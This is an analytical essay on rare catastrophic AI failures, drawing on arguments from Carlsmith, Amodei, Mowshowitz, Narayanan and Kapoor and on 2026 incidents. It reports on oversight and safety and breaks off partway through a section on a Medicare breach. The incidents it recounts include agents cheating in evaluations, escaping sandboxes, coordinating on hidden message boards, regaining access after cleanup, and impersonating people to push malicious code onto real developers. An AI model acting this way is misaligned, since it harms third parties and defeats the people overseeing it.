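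Carlsmith can accept much of Thorstad's case, because Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents would probably do. Thorstad shows that defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit haven't established it, but not that systems with catastrophic goals would be too rare to matter. If one system in 10,000 had such a goal and nobody could stop it, the good behaviour of the other 9,999 would not prevent a catastrophe. Thorstad's case therefore doesn't refute the claim that rare failures could be enough, though that claim still lacks any estimate of how many such systems there would be.

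### Human goals from human text

If goals come from training, what AI systems train on matters. An AI Frontiers essay rejects the idea that their goals are drawn at random, arguing that models that imitate human text are likely to pick up roughly human goals. The classic arguments suggested that much better reasoning would come with a tendency to maximise, but the essay reports no sign of maximising in these models.

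Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because a future designed without one element of it, such as our dislike of boredom, might consist of the same perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace thinks this is the wrong kind of error to worry about in AI, because a program that has learned from many photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found that almost all of them were normal. She also points out that people's values differ, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger.

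One of the faces Grace saw from the face-generating program was neon green goo. She guesses that developers could make such errors very rare, and she may be right. But a model that learned values as well as that program learned faces would behave decently almost all the time and occasionally act nothing like a person. The imitation argument makes a consistently alien goal less likely, but it doesn't resolve the problem of rare failures. Humans pose the same problem, since, as Amodei notes, people grow up learning not to harm others and a fraction of them still do severe harm.

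The AI Frontiers essay warns that reasoning models may drift away from human-like goals during a second phase of training called reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The essay compares this phase to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes cannot understand.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests how reinforcement learning could go wrong. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then gave it real training tasks in which it could. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways, which Amodei interprets as Claude deciding that it must be a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. So reinforcement learning can damage a model's character, at least in some conditions,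 and developers can sometimes repair it once they know what went wrong.

Human-like goals wouldn't guarantee peace either. People and AI systems would compete for scarce resources, and AI Frontiers expects each side's behaviour to depend on what it expects the other to do. It proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, so that cooperation is more beneficial than violence. A war between people and AI systems could be a catastrophe even if no human or AI system had an alien goal or made a random error.

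### "A single, coherent, narrow goal"

Amodei objects mainly that the classic argument assumes a simplified picture of an AI's mind. He says people who think AI will inevitably seek power assume that models are focused only on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose whatever means will best achieve it. Anthropic's own research suggests instead that models pick up a wide range of human-like motivations, or "personas", from the text they train on. Later training seems mostly to select among these rather than install a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone.

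The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to the essay. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says the number of goals is irrelevant and a single goal is just easier to explain. Suppose an AI scores two points for each paperclip and three for each staple, and each takes a gram of steel to make. It will make only staples, and it will try to get all the steel there is. If staples stop scoring after the first million, it will make a million staples and turn the rest of the steel into paperclips. Adding 98 more products would not help people unless the AI also gave enough weight to something people need.

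One commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the accusation was unfair, but also disagreed with Amodei. The commenter argued that when an AI has many simple goals and the value of each levels off at a different rate, nearly all its resources end up going to the goal that levels off most slowly, so it behaves as if it were pursuing a single narrow goal. On this view, Amodei was wrong to call the narrow goal a hidden assumption, because people had argued for it as a conclusion.

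The other half of Amodei's complaint is about how models choose their actions, which counting goals does not address. The staple-making AI compares all its options and takes the best. Mowshowitz replies that an AI could seek power without reasoning like that, since one guided by virtues or rules might also decide that gaining power was good. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become good enough at something.

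Another of Amodei's critics argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power would not be powerful enough for what people want from it, and that even if it were, somebody else could build a stronger one without that restraint. A commenter defending Amodei replied that the first claim is false in practice for at least some kinds of work. A programming model might predict that taking over the world would make it more certain to finish a piece of software, and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code exists. Human experts, too, often see the right move immediately, while novices have to reason from ends to means. But the commenter admits that putting people on the Moon required reasoning about means and ends.

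The defender accepts the critic's point about somebody else building a stronger AI, but considers it separate from the argument Amodei was addressing. The point still matters if rare failures are enough to cause catastrophe, because even if most developers built safely shaped models, one might not.

Amodei still accepts a version of the worry that he considers more moderate and more robust. In this version, AI models develop many strange behaviours. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually for humanity as a whole. A model could become destructive without first calculating that power would be useful. It might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else.

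This is very close to the claim that rare failures are enough. Suppose one running copy in 10,000 develops a lasting aim of its own, and one in 1,000 of those aims is destructive. Among ten million copies, an average of one would have a lasting destructive aim. Amodei doubts that the other copies could always contain it, because some technologies favour the attacker. AI companies also train their systems in similar ways, so the systems meant to defend against it might go wrong too.

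He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that errors varied more between runs when models reasoned for longer. The two trends are compatible, because a model could become steadier within each run while its failures still differed between runs.

The remaining disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz is mostly about probability. Amodei denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable. Mowshowitz finds it obvious that such systems could get out of control, and thinks people will avoid catastrophe only if they act wisely to prevent it.

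### Who would give it the power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, which would apply even to an AI with a terrible goal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. But a capable system can't cause a catastrophe unless it also has power, and they think people can prevent it from getting enough.

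Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a paperclip maximiser would have to prove reliable at less important work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get as far as running a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, rather than as luck.

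They consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, one that further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected their uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved. Research might similarly establish whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for real systems.

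Trying an AI on unimportant work is a good way to catch one that takes instructions too literally, because it will fail early and often. Rare failures are much harder to catch. If a system completes 10,000 low-stakes tasks without a serious failure, its owners can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A system failing at that upper limit would fail about 300 times in a million tasks. Even this estimate assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, and a system that misbehaves only when it controls something important would pass every trial.

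Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception of this kind an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a model's internal workings and use better AI to help. Amodei reports evidence on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some pre-release tests. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. Both findings count against relying on tests alone. But the second required access to the model's internal workings, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among defenders' advantages.

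The pair are confident partly because they believe AI will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. Persuasion matters particularly here because an AI that could talk people into things would be harder to keep away from power.

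Narayanan and Kapoor allow for several exceptions. A single company might become so dominant that an error by its AI agent wiped data from almost every consumer device, though they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. An agent might also escape and copy itself, in which case nobody would have granted it access to anything. They would then rely on strong defences elsewhere, such as better cybersecurity. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also accept that competition can make companies careless, and that regulators were slow to act when this happened in social media.

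Doubts about whether AI will have access to power weaken both arguments for catastrophe. An AI with a wrong goal needs power to defeat people, and a random slip can do permanent harm only if the system controls something vital. In the earlier formula, keeping AI from gaining such power or control lowers N, the number of opportunities for catastrophe. If N were zero, it would not matter how often the AI failed or whether its failures served a goal.

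But a general habit of caution would not reduce N to zero, because organisations can have rare failures too. Suppose 1,000 of them each have a 1 per cent chance of giving an untested system control over something whose failure could be catastrophic. If they decide independently, at least one is almost certain to do it. Catastrophe is also possible without any single system holding decisive power. If hospitals, banks and power companies each adopted the same well-tested model for limited tasks, one flaw in it could still disable all of them on the same day.

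## Are rare failures random, or do they cluster where harm is greatest?

Some opportunities for serious harm will remain however careful people are about giving AI power, so it matters where failures occur as well as how often. An AI system that fails only where nobody can undo the damage can be far more dangerous than one that fails equally often but at random.

If failures are random slips, they should occur across all sorts of tasks, and their rate should hardly change when researchers alter something that would matter only to an AI with an aim, such as whether anyone will review its work. The hot-mess view predicts roughly this pattern, with more failures on long and difficult tasks. The standard argument predicts that failures will cluster where misbehaviour would help the AI get what it wants and would probably succeed. Failures could also cluster under certain conditions without serving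 any aim, as with the payroll program that goes wrong every 29 February.

Two facts help distinguish random failures from failures that cluster where harm is greatest: whether the system's actions served an aim within the run, and whether changing the conditions changes how often the failure happens.

### Varying the conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run the largest experiment on the second point. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 invented work settings. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could hide a message that recommended getting rid of the assistant.

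Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these settings independently. They called six "strategic" because the theory of instrumental convergence implies that these should affect whether misbehaviour is a sensible means to an end. The strategic features included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether someone was about to replace the model, whether a person would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently. They describe the division as a judgement call.

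The strategic and non-strategic features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. Four features had the largest effects: a stated goal, a conflict of goals, an instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and an instruction about acting independently. More capable models were neither more nor less strategic overall, though there was some evidence that they reacted more to conflicts between their goals and people's.

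This is awkward for both sides. Random slips should not depend so much on what the model's goal is. But an AI waiting for a safe moment to misbehave should care a great deal about who is watching and whether its plan would work, and neither of these was among the four largest effects. (The models may also have doubted what the scenarios implied about supervision.)

Failures could cluster without any scheming if separate conditions multiply the odds of misbehaviour, as they do in the team's statistical model. Suppose an AI misbehaves once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, and each of four conditions multiplies the odds by five. Under any one condition, it misbehaves about 0.5 per cent of the time. Under all four together, the odds are 625 to 999, and it misbehaves about 38 per cent of the time. Researchers who tested the conditions one at a time would only see rates of about 0.5 per cent.

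The experiment cannot show how common misbehaviour is in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in their first versions of the settings, so they changed the settings until some appeared. They think this is common in such research. They say a 2025 Anthropic study, in which models blackmailed people who were about to replace them, also lists changes its researchers made to bring out the behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately looking for it.

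Searching for misbehaviour can also distort conclusions about its cause. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement and adjust the wording until it misbehaves. If the misbehaviour becomes rarer when they remove the threat, they may conclude that the model was protecting itself. But they tuned the wording with the threat present, so almost any change might have had the same effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. Their findings are therefore better evidence about causes than most earlier demonstrations, although much of the misbehaviour they studied was fairly mild.

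### Cheating in pursuit of the task

Misbehaviour is not always rare. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes tests in which a model must hack into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters while keeping within set rules. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke a rule or went beyond the scope of the task to reach its goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model sometimes tried to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since AISI's automated monitor probably missed some attempts.

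Some models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, and others by attacking systems outside the exercise or probing the software that scored them. The methods differed between runs, but all were meant to get the string. Error-incoherence could not reveal this because it compares only final results across runs.

One of the most persistent attempts came in a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. One case isn't enough to prove that the impossible task caused this behaviour, but later evidence also suggests that it did.

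AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It warns that cheating could still become more harmful without becoming more frequent, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Something closer to this happened later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the models access to the live internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

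| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent |

If these ten runs had been distributed at random among the 122, Mythos 5 would have accounted for nine or more of them only about once in 3,000 times. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. However, copying does not explain all of the pattern, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently connected their own attack tools to the public internet in the same way.

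In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

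These actions fitted together over many steps, showing a consistency within a run that the hot-mess experiments did not measure. But the agent was trying to complete the exercise people gave it, and AISI found no sign of a goal beyond that task. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can persistently pursue an aim and deceive people along the way, but much weaker evidence that training gives models lasting aims of their own.

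Several conditions seem to have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but not that this is the whole explanation, since agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed.

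### Replaying the decision

Anthropic later restarted the exercise from a particular point in the record of the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. A random slip would seldom happen again at the same place, so by that point the attack had become this model's normal behaviour.

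This looks like triggered misbehaviour, although the trigger included everything the agent had already done in the run, which was partly a matter of chance. The overall attack rate depends on how often runs reach such a point. If one run in 50 reached it, and nothing else led to an attack, Mythos 5 would attack in about 1.7 per cent of runs. If a harder task caused half of all runs to reach it, the same model would attack in about 42 per cent. A low average rate on one set of tasks would then be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

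AISI tested whether the prospect of harming a real person would change Mythos 5's behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out.

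Mythos 5 also erred only in the direction that let it continue. It sometimes justified an attack by wrongly concluding that a real target was simulated, but it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from Anthropic.

These results complicate the idea that failures cluster where harm is greatest. Information about harm neither raised nor lowered how often Mythos 5 attacked, so the model does not seem to have looked for the most harmful opportunity. Such failures can still end up where they do the most damage if the conditions that produce them also make damage more likely. Here, open internet access gave the agent a way around a difficult task and also put real people within its reach.

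Earlier incidents involving Claude clustered differently. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

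The average rate of four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts would have been useless for predicting what would happen in those tests. However, Claude's task there was to attack computers, and the same behaviour in a properly sealed simulation would have affected nobody. The incidents clustered where harm was possible, but this doesn't show that Claude was more inclined to misbehave there.

### Safer in one setting, more dangerous in another

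In September 2026, AISI published results from a new test run entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, carried out an unauthorised attack through open-source software in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters in OpenAI's standard safeguards that are designed to block such attacks.

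Like Mythos 5, Astra combined many steps to pursue one aim. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then clarified in the instructions that only certain local parts of the system were within scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of its attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to refuse, so attacks of this kind would be most likely where nobody is supervising the agent.

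OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic web-browsing and office tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one such simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73.

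Both results can be right, because they come from different conditions. Imagine a million tasks, of which 100 resemble AISI's simulation and the rest resemble OpenAI's. If Sol's flags came from the same number of tasks as Astra's, the expected totals would be:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 999,900 office tasks | 627 | 1,346 |
| Attacks in 100 hacking tasks | 29 | 6 |
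| All failures | 656 | 1,352 |

Astra fails about half as often overall, but it carries out nearly five times as many attacks. If people can undo the office failures but not the attacks, Astra is the more dangerous model despite its lower average failure rate. The table is not a forecast, because the mix of tasks is invented and the public version of Astra has the safeguards that AISI switched off. But the models' ranking does reverse between the two settings, which is some of the clearest evidence that a single failure rate can mislead.

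### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model passes every one of n independent tests. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

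Five models did nothing unauthorised in their 44 runs in July. Even if they are treated as a single model, the limit for them is about 7 per cent. Sol's rate was 3 per cent, so their clean record does not establish that they are safer than Sol.

To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, people would need to run about 3 billion tests without a failure. At a million tests a day, that would take more than eight years.

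Random testing is also a slow way to find triggered misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that arises once in a million tasks, testers need about 3 million random tasks for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it. If they know the condition, they can set it up and may need only one test. AISI built its Astra simulation this way, using what it had learned from earlier incidents. It says that finding kinds of failure which previous models have not shown is still "an urgent and open technical question".

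### Forecasting from near misses

A model that passes a test may have come close to failing it, but a pass-or-fail result leaves that out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet.

They start with a sample of queries, such as attempts to get a model to give dangerous instructions. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger and account for much of the risk. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend.

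In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. If it keeps doing so, the forecast is:

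| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. The trend still indicates that some query in a much larger set will produce the behaviour fairly often.

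Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave a model 100,000 descriptions of its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

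The method improves on counting failures, but it has only been checked up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample. It also relies on the ten highest probabilities in that sample, so the forecast can change depending on which queries were sampled. It works because risk rises gradually towards the worst queries. If a model behaves perfectly until it meets one exact condition and then always misbehaves, the sample may contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

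### When a model recognises the test

Both the 3/n rule and these forecasts assume that the tests resemble real use. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and did not study what happens when queries after release differ from those in the test. The assumption can also fail when the tasks are identical, if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. AISI calls this "evaluation awareness", regards it as a key problem for tests of alignment, and has built a tool that imitates real working environments more closely.

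If a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, only the tests it mistakes for real use are informative. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but mistakes 1 per cent of them for real use. Only those 100 tests count as evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit. Testers seldom know how many of their tests the model mistook for real use. Forecasts from near misses fail in the same way, because a model that never comes close to misbehaving in tests produces no upward trend for forecasters to detect.

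Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because an agent that thinks its targets are imaginary has less reason to avoid harming them. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results for Astra, which may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. The July case is harder to interpret. At one point, the Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the software site it was using was probably real, but it still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. In a later AISI experiment, telling the model that its target was a real person did not make it stop. This weakens the explanation that it acted as it did because it thought its targets were imaginary, but the model may not have believed what it was told.

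Monitoring a system in real use avoids some of these problems. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method after release, so that people can see the highest probabilities of failure rising and intervene before a failure occurs. The data would come from the conditions in which failures matter, and a model could not treat them all as a test. However, the data would cover only the opportunities for failure that had already arisen.

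## Do failures get caught and reversed?

Monitoring prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it before the harm becomes permanent. An AI agent may notice and correct its own mistake during a task, or people may notice what it has done and undo it. These two kinds of recovery can conflict, because an agent that is good at correcting its mistakes is also more likely to finish a plan that people would want to fail.

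### Mistakes that an agent repairs itself

The earlier calculation, in which an agent finished a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts, treated every lapse as final. Most lapses are not. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and c the chance that the agent corrects the error before it does lasting damage. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − c), and the chance of completing n steps without one is:

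(1 − e(1 − c))^n

With e at 1 per cent and n at 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on c.

| Share of errors corrected (c) | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.9 | 37 per cent |
| 0.99 | 90 per cent |
| 0.999 | 99 per cent |

An agent that worked through all 1,000 steps would make about ten errors in every row.

The formula assumes that the last step is no riskier than the first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested language models on a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain their failures. Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, a version of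 Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

Longer records might be harder to read, or the models' earlier mistakes might cause new ones. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suspect that it comes from training models to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models still showed the effect, and telling a model to check its answers didn't eliminate it.

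Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In the formula, reasoning stopped e from rising after a mistake. It did not raise c, because the task scored each addition separately and a wrong total could stay wrong.

In an older study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read a sample of agents' failed attempts. They found that GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had just failed, while newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes. Agents still struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback, which matters because an agent can only correct an error it can detect.

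### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Kwa and colleagues also measured each agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that their data could be explained simply if an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Its time horizon would then behave like a radioactive half-life, so an agent that succeeded on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in 1,000 ten-hour tasks.

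Ord's model implies that the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Later researchers therefore tried a more flexible curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, as Ord proposed. When κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for humans. Ord has since accepted that the risk probably declines. A value between about 0.63 and 0.82 would produce the gap that Kwa and colleagues measured.

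The shape makes little difference near the 50 per cent horizon and a great deal far beyond it.

| κ | 80 per cent horizon, as a share of the 50 per cent horizon | Success on a task ten times the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | about 1/3 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.9 | about 1/3.5 | 0.4 per cent |
| 0.6 | about 1/6.6 | 6 per cent |
| 0.37 (humans) | about 1/21 | 20 per cent |

With κ at 0.6, an agent is less reliable on short tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, but about 65 times more likely to complete very long ones, which would presumably include a takeover plan.

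*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that these curves don't prove that agents settle into a task and recover from their slips, because the curves compare different tasks and don't follow an agent through any one of them. If half of all tasks gave an agent a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour, and the other half a 5 per cent chance, average success would be about 73 per cent on one-hour tasks, 58 per cent on two-hour tasks and 49 per cent on three-hour tasks. Each hour would appear less dangerous than the one before, although the risk within each task never changed. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Researchers can find out whether the risk falls within tasks or only differs between them by running the same tasks repeatedly. Until they have done so for the newest models, nobody can work out c from time horizons.

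### Better at work, and better at harm

Companies want c to rise, whatever its present value, because customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. Suppose there are a million projects of 1,000 steps each, with a 1 per cent chance of error at every step, and that the agent has adopted a harmful aim in ten of the projects.

| c | Ordinary projects with a lasting error | Harmful plans completed |
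|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 632,000 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 95,000 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 9.9 |

Better self-correction reduces accidents, but it also makes a rare harmful run far more likely to succeed. Most of the rise in completed harmful plans comes before c reaches 0.99. Raising c from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine-tenths of the remaining accidents and adds less than one completed plan. So the argument that reliability is dangerous applies mainly to agents that still cannot finish long tasks, and is a poor reason to leave a highly capable agent prone to accidents.

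The right-hand column also assumes that nobody resists. An agent can retry a failed command, but if the failure has alerted an engineer, retrying won't undo that. For a plan that people would oppose, c depends partly on whether they notice the agent's mistakes and how fast they respond. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them pass OpenAI's tests of their hacking skills, which ran in environments intended to be isolated from the internet. About 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation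 Redwood Research.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs came two months earlier. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried unsuccessfully to attack the internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and by the next day others were finding such notes and writing their own. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had.

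A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the service crashed. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board by another method, and they soon regained internet access.

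The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. On 20 July, after a fresh alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and only then realised that the intruders were probably its own agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

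OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began to rebuild the compromised systems. It reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The earlier clean-up had also missed secret key material left over from the previous activity. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found this material and used it to give themselves administrator access again.

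### Medicare, and Anthropic's three victims

The second incident began before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light after it. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

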